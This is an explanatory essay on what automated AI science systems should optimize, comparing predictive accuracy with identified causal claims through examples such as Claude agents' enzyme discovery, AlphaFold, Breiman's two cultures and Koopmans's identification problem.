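# What Automated Science Systems Should Optimize, and How Each Objective Can Mislead

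## What automated science systems do and what they can be told to aim for

An automated science system, which researchers also call an AI scientist, is software that carries out several steps of research with little human direction. It is usually built on a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Developers add a by now fairly standard set of parts to the model so that it can do research. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, list a way to search the published literature, tools for writing and running code, several copies of the model, called agents, with different roles (usually including a critic), and a shared notebook that carries over from one step to the next. A minority of systems also operate laboratory equipment.

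The ambition to automate science is older than language models. In the 2000s a British project built Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam as the first machine to find new scientific knowledge by repeatedly forming hypotheses, testing them physically and revising them. King, who helped build Adam, reserves the term "AI scientist" for systems that combine those steps. A program that predicts protein shapes does not qualify, however accurate it is, because people give it the problem, the data and the measure of success.

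A much larger example dates from September 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a set of Claude agents one research brief, to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task and a second reviewed it. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside it, and filed 19 reports for people to read. One report described an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria, with a partner gene and a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside it. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists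 turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Denario, developed by astrophysicists and computer scientists, works on theory and existing data. Its agents search the literature, write and run analysis code, and test hypotheses in turn. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet et al., 2026) describes a 2026 demonstration in which researchers asked Denario to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity mathematically consistent, and it found them.

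Each of these systems needs a way to distinguish better results from worse ones. A system's epistemic objective is the measure of success in gaining knowledge that people use training, search or selection to increase. A system generally has more than one, because people can set objectives at four different places.

### Where an objective enters

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust it toward answers that human raters prefer. Neither step directly rewards true statements about nature, and the second may narrow what the model proposes. Bisht and colleagues argue that raters favour familiar ideas that agree with their beliefs, which pushes the model toward consensus. They asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the answers converged.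 That fits their explanation, but the models also learned from much the same literature, which could produce the same convergence by itself. Whatever the cause, the convergence affects later steps, because a critic agent that ranks the hypotheses is choosing among ideas the model was already inclined to produce.

Once the system is running, a second objective steers its search. The system generates many candidates, which may be hypotheses, equations or programs, and keeps the ones that score well. Google's Co-Scientist has agents debate biomedical hypotheses and rank them in a kind of tournament. In the enzyme hunt, the candidates were possible partner genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's preprint on the find, that conventional genome-mining software fixes in advance which features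 count as novel, so it misses any oddity outside that list. The Claude agents scored candidates too, but the run's best-known result seems to have depended less on the scoring than on one agent's freedom to follow up something odd. According to Constantin, the agent was going through the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it picked out the repeats "by eye". It then worked out how many copies there were, checked them against systems already described and looked for earlier papers before writing up the find.

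Systems use a third objective to choose which experiment to run next. The robot Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between several rival hypotheses about yeast genes. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early drug discovery and put more weight on finding effective ones efficiently. Both robots ran a loop of experiment and revision, but an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations may not be the one most likely to find a promising drug.

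*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) formalizes the choice of experiments. A hypothesis h is a small program that takes an experiment x and predicts its outcome y. The true mechanism, f*, is hidden, but the outcome of each experiment depends on it. The system can run a fixed number of experiments and should choose them to minimize E[δ(h, f*)], the expected error of its hypothesis relative to the true mechanism. In NewtonBench, a benchmark (a standard test) of this kind, f* may be an altered law of gravitation. An experiment sets two masses and the distance between them, and the outcome is the force. The benchmark's designers know f*, so they can compute the error exactly. A biologist studying an unfamiliar viral enzyme cannot, and must choose a substitute objective to guide the experiments.

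Finally, a person or a model has to select what the system reports. The AI Scientist, a system first described in 2024 that writes whole machine-learning papers, puts its manuscripts through simulated peer review, so the measure is a model's assessment of the write-up. In the enzyme hunt, a second agent reviewed each task, and people then read the 19 reports and chose one to follow up in the laboratory. There, Anthropic's scientists found that the cell transcribes the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, those RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on those RNAs.

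Whether this amounts to a discovery depends on the measure. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, relays a biologist's widely shared objection that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The work has barely started by that standard. The run did well on novelty, although Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the pattern. If that work was unpublished, an agent could not have found it by searching the literature.

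### The objectives on offer

People still choose nearly all of these measures. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call optimization the "easy problem" once a scientist has specified the input, the output and a way to compare the output with the truth. The hard problem is deciding what to optimize, which they judged to be beyond the algorithms of the time. Developers have since begun to automate part of it. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) treats the search for a good objective as an iterative task in its own right, which scientists otherwise do by trial and error. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes a system that generates many objectives and combines them by weighted vote. According to the paper, a simpler fix, using a higher-level objective to choose objectives, "pushes the same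 specification and gaming problem up one level".

One could also combine several objectives. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) offers a schema in which the value of a test is a weighted sum of its gains in prediction, causal identification, explanation, novelty and information, with further weights for cost and risk. The paper uses this schema to sort existing systems. Specialized models mostly optimize prediction, for example, while self-driving laboratories, which choose and run physical experiments in a closed loop, optimize information gain. Somebody must still set the weights, and if the weight on causal identification is zero, a system can earn a high total without learning what causes anything.

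The main candidates, some of them in routine use and others mostly proposals, are these:

| Objective | What it rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive fit | Outputs that match observations, best measured on data the model has not seen | The average distance between where a model places each part of a protein and where it really sits |
| Identified causal claims | Statements about causes that the data and stated assumptions can settle | An estimate of what a drug does, with the assumptions behind it |
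| Theoretical virtues | Features that count in a theory's favour, such as simplicity or scope | Preferring the shorter of two equations that fit equally well |
| Information gain or surprise | Experiments expected to change beliefs, or results that did change them | Adam's choice of experiments that separate rival hypotheses |
| Survival of severe tests | Claims that passed a test they would probably have failed if false | A risky prediction, made before the experiment, that comes true |
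| A reviewer's or benchmark's score | Whatever the reviewer or the benchmark marks highly | The AI Scientist's simulated peer review |

### Seeing and setting

Much of the disagreement over this table is about the difference between predicting an outcome and causing it. A storm is more likely when a barometer's needle falls, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't change the weather.

Suppose that air pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, that the barometer needle always follows the pressure, and that storms come on 15 of the low-pressure days and on 4 of the other 80. Someone who sees a low needle should then expect a storm with probability 15/20, or 75%. This is written P(storm | needle = low), the probability of a storm given that one observes a low needle. Now suppose someone holds the needle at "low" every day. Storms still come on 19 days in 100, so the probability of a storm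 when one sets the needle, written P(storm | do(needle = low)), is 19%. Both numbers are correct, but a system that reported the first as the second would be badly wrong about the effect of setting the needle, even though its forecasts from observed readings would remain excellent.

Setting a variable from outside, as the finger does, is an intervention. The mechanism is the structure that determines how the system responds when somebody changes part of it. Here, air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, and neither of those affects the other. Pressure is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes the needle and storms go together.

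The usual safeguard in machine learning does not catch this mistake. Modellers keep back some of their data, called held-out data, and use it only to test the finished model. This test exposes a model that has merely memorized its examples, but a rule based on the needle passes because the needle predicts next year's storms as well as last year's.

Suppose an analyst has only the logbook, which records the needle's position and any storms. The entries are consistent with the needle causing storms, but also with something unrecorded causing both the needle's movements and the storms. These two explanations give the same forecasts but disagree about whether pushing the needle with a finger would affect storms. Informally, a question is identified when every model compatible with the data's distribution and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. The forecasting question is therefore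 identified from the logbook alone, but the question about pushing the needle is not, and more entries of the same kind would not change that. Answering it requires an extra assumption, such as that a needle behind glass cannot affect the atmosphere, or an experiment in which someone pushes the needle on randomly chosen days.

Some systems can run that experiment. In NewtonBench the system sets the masses and the distance itself, so predicting well there means predicting what follows an intervention. A system that only reads databases can predict well without being able to predict the effects of an intervention. The virus produces the RNAs in quantity, which suggests that the enzyme uses them, but to find out, someone would have to disable the enzyme or the repeats and observe what changed.

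### Why mathematics is a special case

Automated research has moved fastest where results are easy to check, and mathematics is the extreme case. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof. Bisht and colleagues note that it accepts the proof or returns a detailed error within seconds, and they do not dispute claims of autonomous discovery in such fields. Passing the checker is close to an ideal objective for a system in training or in the middle of a search, because an accepted proof means the statement is true. People still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what they meant and whether it was worth proving.

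The natural sciences have no comparable check. Bisht and colleagues give the example of searching for new battery materials. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and chemists must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) explain why this limits a method that has worked in mathematics. Generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades, but the method relies on checks that take very little time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

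Cheaper laboratories would narrow that gap but not close it. A program can work out what follows from data and assumptions, but it cannot take a sentence such as "this gene causes that disease" and confirm that it is true. If the assumptions are wrong, the output may be wrong too, with no error message. King observes that nature, unlike a human opponent, is not trying to deceive anyone. That is an advantage, but data can still mislead, as the barometer's logbook does.

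### Five views and three disputes

There are five competing views about what should replace the checker, and each leads to a different treatment of the barometer. The first is that a system should optimize prediction, because a record of accurate forecasts on new data is the most secure thing science has. Such a system would use the needle to forecast storms. The second is that a system should assert a cause only when the causal question is identified, so it could not use the logbook to give advice about moving the needle. The third is that it should aim for explanation, so it would prefer the account that includes air pressure, which also covers what happens when someone carries the barometer up a hill. The fourth is that it should seek information gain or surprise, so it would look for the observation that would teach it the most, and might push the needle next. The fifth is that it should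 be rewarded for severe tests and honest inquiry. On this view, a claim earns credit by surviving an attempt to refute it, and an investigator earns credit by making that attempt and reporting the result.

The views differ on three questions. The first is whether a system that keeps improving its predictions will eventually find the right mechanism, or whether it can predict very well indefinitely with the wrong one. The second is what happens when a capable system optimizes hard for its score, given that every score in the table is a proxy for knowledge. The third is whether a system can tell how far its evidence reaches and avoid drawing conclusions beyond that point.

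## The case for optimizing prediction

Optimizing prediction means judging an automated science system by how close its forecasts come to observations it has not yet seen. Whether its equations describe anything real is a separate question, and the strictest defenders of prediction do not think science has to answer it. Philosophers call their position instrumentalism: a theory is a tool for predicting observations and should be judged only by whether it works. When Copernicus published his account of the planets in 1543, the theologian Andreas Osiander added an unsigned preface telling readers that the hypotheses need not be true, provided the calculations matched observations. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, notes that navigators went on using Ptolemy's rival astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre, until recently, long after scientists had shown it to be wrong. Shmueli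 also quotes the statistician W. Edwards Deming as saying that "the only useful function of a statistician is to make predictions."

Most scientists who argue for prediction today accept that mechanisms exist and would like to find them. But they argue that theories should be judged by their accuracy on new data, because that is the measure scientists find hardest to fool themselves about.

### Two cultures

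*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the best-known modern statement of this view. Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns input variables x into responses y, with only x and y visible to the analyst. One culture of statisticians assumes an equation for what happens inside the box, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. The other treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function, however complicated, that predicts y on data kept back for testing. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he thought many of them were deceiving themselves. Conclusions drawn from a fitted equation describe that equation, and they apply to nature only if the equation resembles it. The usual checks of that resemblance were weak. In one simulation with seven input variables, they did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship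 was extremely curved.

Errors on a test set can show that a model has failed without any argument over whether its assumptions are reasonable. In the 1970s Breiman, then a consultant, worked on a project to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, using more than 450 weather variables. The team fitted its equations to five years of records and tested them on the next two. The equations raised too many false alarms, and Breiman called the project a failure.

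He also objected that an assumed equation may be only one of many that predict about equally well but differ on which variables matter. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five for a regression, and usually many of them predict within 1% of the best. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one death. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that someone who assumes an equation therefore cannot determine which one generated the data. Breiman preferred not to choose a single model, and his random forest method grows many decision trees on randomly varied versions of the data and combines their votes.

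Breiman tried a random forest on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, had an error rate of 17.4% and identified variables 7 and 11 as the important ones. The forest had an error rate of 12.3% and identified variables 12 and 17. Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism. This is hard to dispute as a warning against trusting inaccurate models, because a regression that barely beats predicting that everyone survives gives little reason to believe what it implies about causes. But variables 12 and 17 were closely correlated, and either one alone predicted as well as both together. A doctor who could change one of them would need to know which, if either, affects survival, and accuracy on these records cannot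 show that.

### What a held-out test catches

In the 2010s psychologists found that many published results did not hold up when the studies were repeated. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argued that neglect of prediction was partly to blame. The basic problem is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its sample. In their example, a regression with 20 weak predictors fitted to 50 people appears, on average, to account for 45% of the variance in the outcome. The predictors account for 7% in the whole population, and the fitted equation accounts for 2% in new people.

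They regard *p*-hacking, trying several analyses and keeping the one that gives a favourable result, as the same fault committed by a person. According to a demonstration they cite, moderate freedom in choices such as which outcome to analyse and which other variables to include can push the false-positive rate above 60%. Readers rarely see *p*-hacking because papers seldom list the discarded analyses.

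A sealed test set avoids this problem. Analysts can explore the rest of the data freely, and if they convince themselves of a pattern that isn't real, their predictions will score poorly on the test set. An automated science system probably needs this protection more than a psychologist does, since it can try thousands of analyses in an afternoon. Looking at the test data early weakens the protection, and so does letting information leak from it, which can happen through a step as routine as rescaling the whole data set before splitting it.

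Held-out error also lets researchers compare very different models on one scale. They can score a neural network, a regression, a hand-built theory and a trivial rule on the same forecasts. Yarkoni and Westfall discuss a careful European study of 692 adolescents that used brain scans, genes and behaviour at age 14 to predict binge drinking at 16. Its model was right up to 70% of the time, against 55% by chance, but a clinician could have done almost as well by asking the 14-year-olds whether they smoked.

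### Decisions that need only a forecast

Sometimes a forecast is all that anyone needs. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two decisions about rain. An official facing a drought wonders whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A commuter wondering whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. Write X for the action, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a little more X on the payoff is then

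dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The first term is what the action is worth in itself at a given outcome, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂X, the causal effect of the action on the outcome. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so for the commuter the second term is zero and prediction is enough. A rain dance is worth nothing in itself, so for the official only the second term remains.

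Their real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a model to the insurance records of 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. They estimate that giving those patients' operations to other eligible patients with medium risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived.

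The example is persuasive, but it depends on causal knowledge that did not come from the model. Doctors already knew that joint replacement relieves pain. The researchers also had to assume that the operation does not cause later deaths, which is why they excluded deaths in the first month. A forecast is enough once someone has settled the causal part of a problem, but in research that part is often still unknown.

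### Protein structure

Protein structure is probably the greatest success of optimizing prediction in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for about fifty years biologists could not reliably work out the shape from the chain. Since 1994 they have run a contest called CASP, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured or will soon measure but have not made public. In the 2020 contest AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

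A protein's structure can explain a good deal, such as why a drug fits one protein and not another, but AlphaFold 2 did not explain folding. It predicts the final shape without the steps by which the chain gets there. It also relies heavily on comparisons with related proteins, because two positions that tend to change together over evolution usually touch in the folded shape. These shared changes are an excellent clue to the shape, but they don't make the protein fold, and many chains will fold in a test tube whatever their relatives look like. The difference matters when someone alters the chain, because AlphaFold 2 often predicts nearly the same shape as before even when a single mutation disrupts the real protein.

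### Why a false model can predict better

One might still hope that the true model, if a system ever found it, would win any contest for accuracy. Shmueli explains why it may not. Let f̂(x) be the prediction that a fitted model makes for a new case with inputs x. Its expected squared error has three parts:

expected prediction error = Var(Y) + bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is noise, the scatter in Y that would remain for those inputs even if one knew the true relationship exactly. Bias is how far off the model's average prediction would be, over all the samples one might have drawn, because the model has the wrong form. Var(f̂(x)) is how much the prediction would vary from sample to sample because one estimates the model's parameters from limited data. Someone who wants an explanation tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants a forecast minimizes the total and will accept some bias if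 that reduces variance by more.

Take an outcome with two real causes:

Y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + noise

Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance 1, and let the noise have variance σ². An analyst has n observations. Each coefficient that the analyst estimates adds about σ²/n to the average error. Leaving out x₂ saves that amount and costs b², the average squared size of the missing effect. The false model therefore predicts better whenever

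b² < σ²/n

With b = 0.1, σ = 1 and n = 50, leaving out x₂ adds 0.01 to the expected error and removes 0.02, so the true model's expected error is about 1.04 and the false model's is about 1.03. The false model predicts better because a typical estimate of b from 50 observations is off by about 0.14, while assuming that b is zero is off by only 0.1.

A system that selects models by held-out error will tend to drop x₂ here, and anyone who reads the result as a list of causes will conclude that x₂ has no effect. More data fixes this problem, though it could not fix the one with the barometer's logbook. The two models have equal held-out error at 100 observations, and the true model has lower error beyond that.

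Explanation and prediction also call for different variables. Shmueli points out that the barrel helps explain a wine's quality but can't help predict it while the grapes are still on the vine. In Netflix's contest to predict customers' film ratings, one leading team found it useful to know which films a customer had chosen to rate. Details such as a film's actors and director surely explain some of people's taste, but they did not improve the team's best models.

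### Reading a predictor as an explanation

*The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes the mistake of using a model tuned for prediction to explain a phenomenon while overlooking the tradeoffs of that tuning. In one of its examples, a team trained a program to tell men's brains from women's by the shape of the cortex, and it was right 97% of the time. The team then reported that the main differences lay in the frontal and limbic lobes, because features there carried the most weight in the program. But the method assumes that only a few features matter, so it would tend to produce a short list whatever the brains were like.

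The opposite mistake is to treat differences between models as evidence that the phenomenon itself varies. Several teams had predicted emotions from brain scans, and their models relied on different parts of the brain. A prominent psychologist took this disagreement as support for the theory that emotions have no fixed signature in the brain. Del Giudice objects that the Rashomon effect could produce the same disagreement even if the signatures were perfectly stable. The theory may be right, but the disagreement is poor evidence for it. Similarly, when an automated science system repeats an analysis and gets a different list of important variables, the phenomenon may be unstable, or the model alone may be.

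Very large neural networks partly escape the trade-off between bias and variance. Once a model has far more parameters than data points, its variance can start to fall again, so it may predict well with little bias. Del Giudice accepts that such a network can represent a phenomenon accurately, but argues that the representation is so tangled that people can hardly use it as an explanation. Some researchers fit a simpler, more readable model to imitate the network, but this brings the trade-off back.

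Defenders of prediction can accept nearly all of this. Yarkoni and Westfall write that randomized experiments should remain the standard for causal conclusions, and they recommend focusing on prediction now because they expect it to lead to better explanations later. A theory that captures something real should be more likely to survive a test on new data. Shmueli adds that prediction is useful even to researchers whose main goal is explanation. The accuracy of the best available black-box model indicates how predictable a phenomenon is, and if a theory predicts far less well, there is something left to find. Breiman advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why. However, *When prediction replaces explanation* (Knauff, Butz and colleagues, 2026) calls the trend a threat to psychological science.

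The reply works well for researchers who go on to ask why, but less well for an automated science system whose only objective is to minimize held-out error, because nothing in that objective would make the system ask why.

### Three grades of prediction

Much of this dispute is about how far the new data may differ from the old. Prediction is easiest on similar data, such as more patients from the same hospital or more days from the same logbook. Testing on a random split of a data set measures only this kind of prediction. Predicting in new settings, where conditions have changed, is harder, and predicting what happens under an intervention is hardest.

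The statistician David Cox raised the point in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. He accepted, with some reluctance, that a black box may be best when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term flood forecasting. But he thought that in much prediction the new cases differ from the old. His examples were how Britain's ongoing epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop, and how many cancers the United States would avoid each year if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. Cox wrote that such forecasts become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman disputed much of the comment but agreed with this passage.

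A model can predict well in familiar conditions but badly in new settings or under interventions. A barometer forecasts storms well where its owner has always kept it. Up a mountain, where the pressure is always lower, the same cutoff for low pressure would predict storms nearly every day. If someone moved the needle by hand, the forecast would be useless. AlphaFold 2 did well in 2020 even on proteins unlike any with a known structure, which is a fair test of new settings. It has more trouble with single mutations, which are interventions on the amino acid chain.

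The case for optimizing prediction is strongest when predictions must stay accurate under intervention. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on neuroscience and machine learning, illustrates this with L-DOPA, a drug that eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. A program might learn to predict symptom relief from the presence of headaches. Its predictions would fail if patients took a painkiller, which would remove the headaches but not the relief. Predictions based on dopamine would still hold. The essay describes a current view in statistics and machine learning that a causal explanation is just a prediction that stays accurate under intervention. It adds that such accuracy may be necessary for causation but does not by itself reveal the mechanism. Finding the mechanism requires measuring and manipulating its parts.

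A system optimized to predict the effects of interventions would estimate P(Y | do(X = x)), whereas an ordinary forecaster estimates P(Y | X = x). It would still be optimizing a predictive score, and in NewtonBench the ordinary score already measures this. Anyone who wants systems to learn causes could accept this objective almost as it stands. But a forecast about an intervention can be scored directly only after someone has carried out the intervention. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, and nobody can rerun a country's economy with a different interest rate. For such questions, the held-out data contain no direct test of the causal claim, so a predictive score cannot settle whether that claim is justified.

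## The case for requiring identified causal claims

On the second view, an automated science system should assert that X causes Y only if its data and stated assumptions settle the question. If they don't, the system should report the range of answers that remain possible, or work out what new data would narrow that range. More than a century ago, economists trying to work out buyers' behaviour from market records ran into questions that their data could not settle.

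### Supply and demand

In 1914 the economist Henry Moore published "statistical laws of demand" fitted to records of prices and quantities. For crops, the price fell as the quantity rose, as one would expect of demand. For pig iron, the price rose with the quantity, and Moore presented this as a new kind of demand law. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) recounts the objection that Wright, another economist, made in a review the next year. Rain changes the harvest, so it shifts the supply of crops while leaving the demand for them much the same. But rain also affects business conditions, and through them the demand for iron. Moore's law for pig iron was therefore probably closer to a supply curve, which shows how much more producers make when buyers pay more. It might have forecast prices well enough in ordinary years, but Wright argued that it would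 have failed if producers had quadrupled their output in the hope of higher prices.

Each recorded price and quantity marks a point where a supply curve crosses a demand curve. Both curves move about, so the points need not trace either of them. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, showed that no number of observations would help. Take a simple market with quantity q and price p:

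demand: q = a − p + u

supply: q = b + p + v

Here a and b are constants, and u and v are shifts that nobody observes. Buyers take one unit less when the price rises by one, and sellers offer one unit more. Koopmans imagined a prankster who adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and passes off the result as demand:

q = (2a + b)/3 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3

Every observation satisfies this equation, because every observation satisfies the two equations used to build it. Its curve also slopes downwards, as a demand curve should. But it implies that buyers are only a third as sensitive to price as they really are, so a government that used it would mispredict the effect of a sales tax. The prankster can fake the supply equation in the same way.

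Now suppose that rainfall affects supply but not demand. The analyst can then identify the demand equation, because any mixture of it with the supply equation would include rainfall. To identify the supply equation too, the analyst needs something that shifts demand alone, such as consumers' income. The price records do not show that rainfall leaves demand unchanged, so the analyst has to know this beforehand.

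### The formal definition

Koopmans separated two kinds of ignorance. The first comes from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Identification concerns only the second, which would remain even if the analyst knew the exact distribution of the data.

Let P be the distribution of the observed data and A the stated assumptions. A query q is a question that has a definite answer q(M) in every model M, such as how much Y would change if someone set X to 1. The identified set collects the answers from all the models that the evidence allows:

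I = { q(M) : M satisfies A and implies P }

The query is identified if *I* contains a single answer. It is partially identified if *I* contains several answers but rules some out. Models that imply the same *P* are observationally equivalent. Econometricians have since coined more terms for identification, and *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) counts over two dozen. But *Position* (McCormick, 2026) proposes a definition for machine learning that is close to Koopmans's.

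Under this definition, identification is a property of a question, so the same market records can be enough to identify the slope of demand but not the slope of supply. Identification also depends on the assumptions in A. If one of them is false, the set of answers may shrink to a single wrong answer.

### One correlation, three explanations

Suppose a system has data on the activity of a gene, X, and the severity of a disease, Y, in a very large number of patients. Both variables follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Three explanations fit:

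| Explanation | Equations | Expected Y when one sees X = 1 | Expected Y when one sets X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = e₁ and Y = 0.6X + e₂ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y causes X | Y = e₁ and X = 0.6Y + e₂ | 0.6 | 0 |
| A hidden factor H causes both | X = √0.6·H + e₁ and Y = √0.6·H + e₂ | 0.6 | 0 |

The e terms are independent noise, with variances set so that X and Y each have variance 1. In the top row, 0.6X contributes 0.36 to the variance of Y and e₂ contributes the other 0.64. In the bottom row, H has variance 1 and contributes 0.6 to the variance of each variable. H also produces all of the correlation between X and Y, which is √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6.

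To set X to 1, we replace the equation for X with X = 1 and leave the other equation unchanged. In the model where X causes Y, the expected value of Y becomes 0.6. In the other two models, X does not appear in the equation for Y, so Y is unaffected.

The means, variances and correlation determine a normal distribution, so the three models agree on every probability that involves only X and Y. Researchers with data from a billion patients could estimate the correlation to four decimal places and still not know which model is correct. A held-out test would not help, because each model would earn the same score. A company considering a drug against the gene would therefore learn nothing from either about whether the drug could work.

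The problem is worse if X can affect Y while a hidden factor H also affects both. Let X = √0.8·H + e₁, where e₁ has variance 0.2, and let Y = 2√0.8·H − X. The variances are again 1 and the correlation is again 0.6, but setting X to 1 now changes the expected Y by −1. Raising the gene's activity would relieve the disease, even though high activity goes with severe disease in the records. Other coefficients can produce any effect at all with the same correlation, so without further assumptions the correlation does not even bound the effect.

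### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this is the normal condition and isn't limited to cases with two variables and convenient equations. They work with structural causal models, like the small ones in the table, which consist of an equation for each variable and a probability distribution for the unobserved background factors. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions about such a model into three layers: seeing (what can I infer about Y from observing X = 1?), doing (what happens to Y if I set X to 1?) and imagining (would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?).

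Their theorem states that the layers almost never collapse into one another. If a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that facts at a lower layer settle everything at a higher one. Seeing and doing never collapse, because for any model one can construct another with the same observed distribution but different effects of intervention.

The proof shows how to construct the second model. If the variables depend on one another, the second model attributes all of that dependence to a single hidden factor, as in the bottom row of the table. If they are independent, the second model includes an effect that produces no correlation. Suppose half the patients take a drug, and half of each group recover, so treatment and recovery are unrelated in the data. The drug may do nothing. It is also possible that the untreated patients who did not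 recover, a quarter of the total, would have recovered with the drug, and that everyone else would fare the same either way. The records would be identical in both cases, but in the second, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

Experiments have a similar limit. A randomized trial might find that half of the patients given a drug survive, as do half of those not given it. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have lived. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations, so it cannot show whether the drug caused the death of a particular patient who took it.

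Bareinboim and colleagues add that causal inference remains possible despite the theorem. The theorem shows that answering a question at a higher layer requires more than data from a lower one, and much of the field works on determining what additional information is enough.

### What restores identification

Randomization is the most direct remedy. If a coin flip decides the value of X, neither Y nor a hidden factor can influence it. In the gene example, only the model in which X causes Y would still predict a correlation. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a certain drug than among the others, because doctors are good at picking the patients who will benefit. But giving the drug to everyone would produce a survival rate of 25%, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

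When researchers cannot randomize, they may be able to measure the confounders and adjust for them. If Z includes every common cause of X and Y, and nothing that X itself affects, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values of Z. In words, one compares cases that share the same Z and then averages the comparisons. This requires each value of X to occur at each value of Z. The barometer of the earlier example fails on that count even if the logbook also records the air pressure. Its needle always follows the pressure, so there are no days with low pressure and a high needle to compare with the rest. A cheap barometer whose needle sometimes stuck would be more informative. The harder requirement is that Z leaves out no common cause, and data on X, Y and Z cannot generally confirm that.

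An instrument is a variable that affects X, affects Y only through X, and shares no hidden causes with Y. Dividing the instrument's effect on Y by its effect on X gives an estimate of X's effect on Y. Wright used weather as an instrument in a 1928 book on tariffs. If a drought raises the price of butter by 10% and buyers then take 5% less, demand falls by about 0.5% for each 1% increase in price. The method requires outside knowledge of how the instrument acts in each market, as Moore's rainfall shows. Rain shifts supply in the crop market and so reveals the demand curve, but it shifts demand in the pig iron market, where it would reveal the supply curve. A system that assumed rain always shifts supply would mistake the pig iron supply curve for a demand curve, as Moore did.

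Data from several environments can also help, provided the mechanism is the same in all of them. Suppose that at another hospital, an unrelated influence on the gene's activity raises the variance of X from 1 to 4 without directly affecting Y. If X causes Y, the slope of Y on X is still 0.6. If Y causes X, or a hidden factor causes both, the slope drops to 0.6/4, or 0.15. McCormick describes a general method based on this idea, invariant causal prediction, which looks for a set of predictors whose relationship to the outcome stays the same in every environment.

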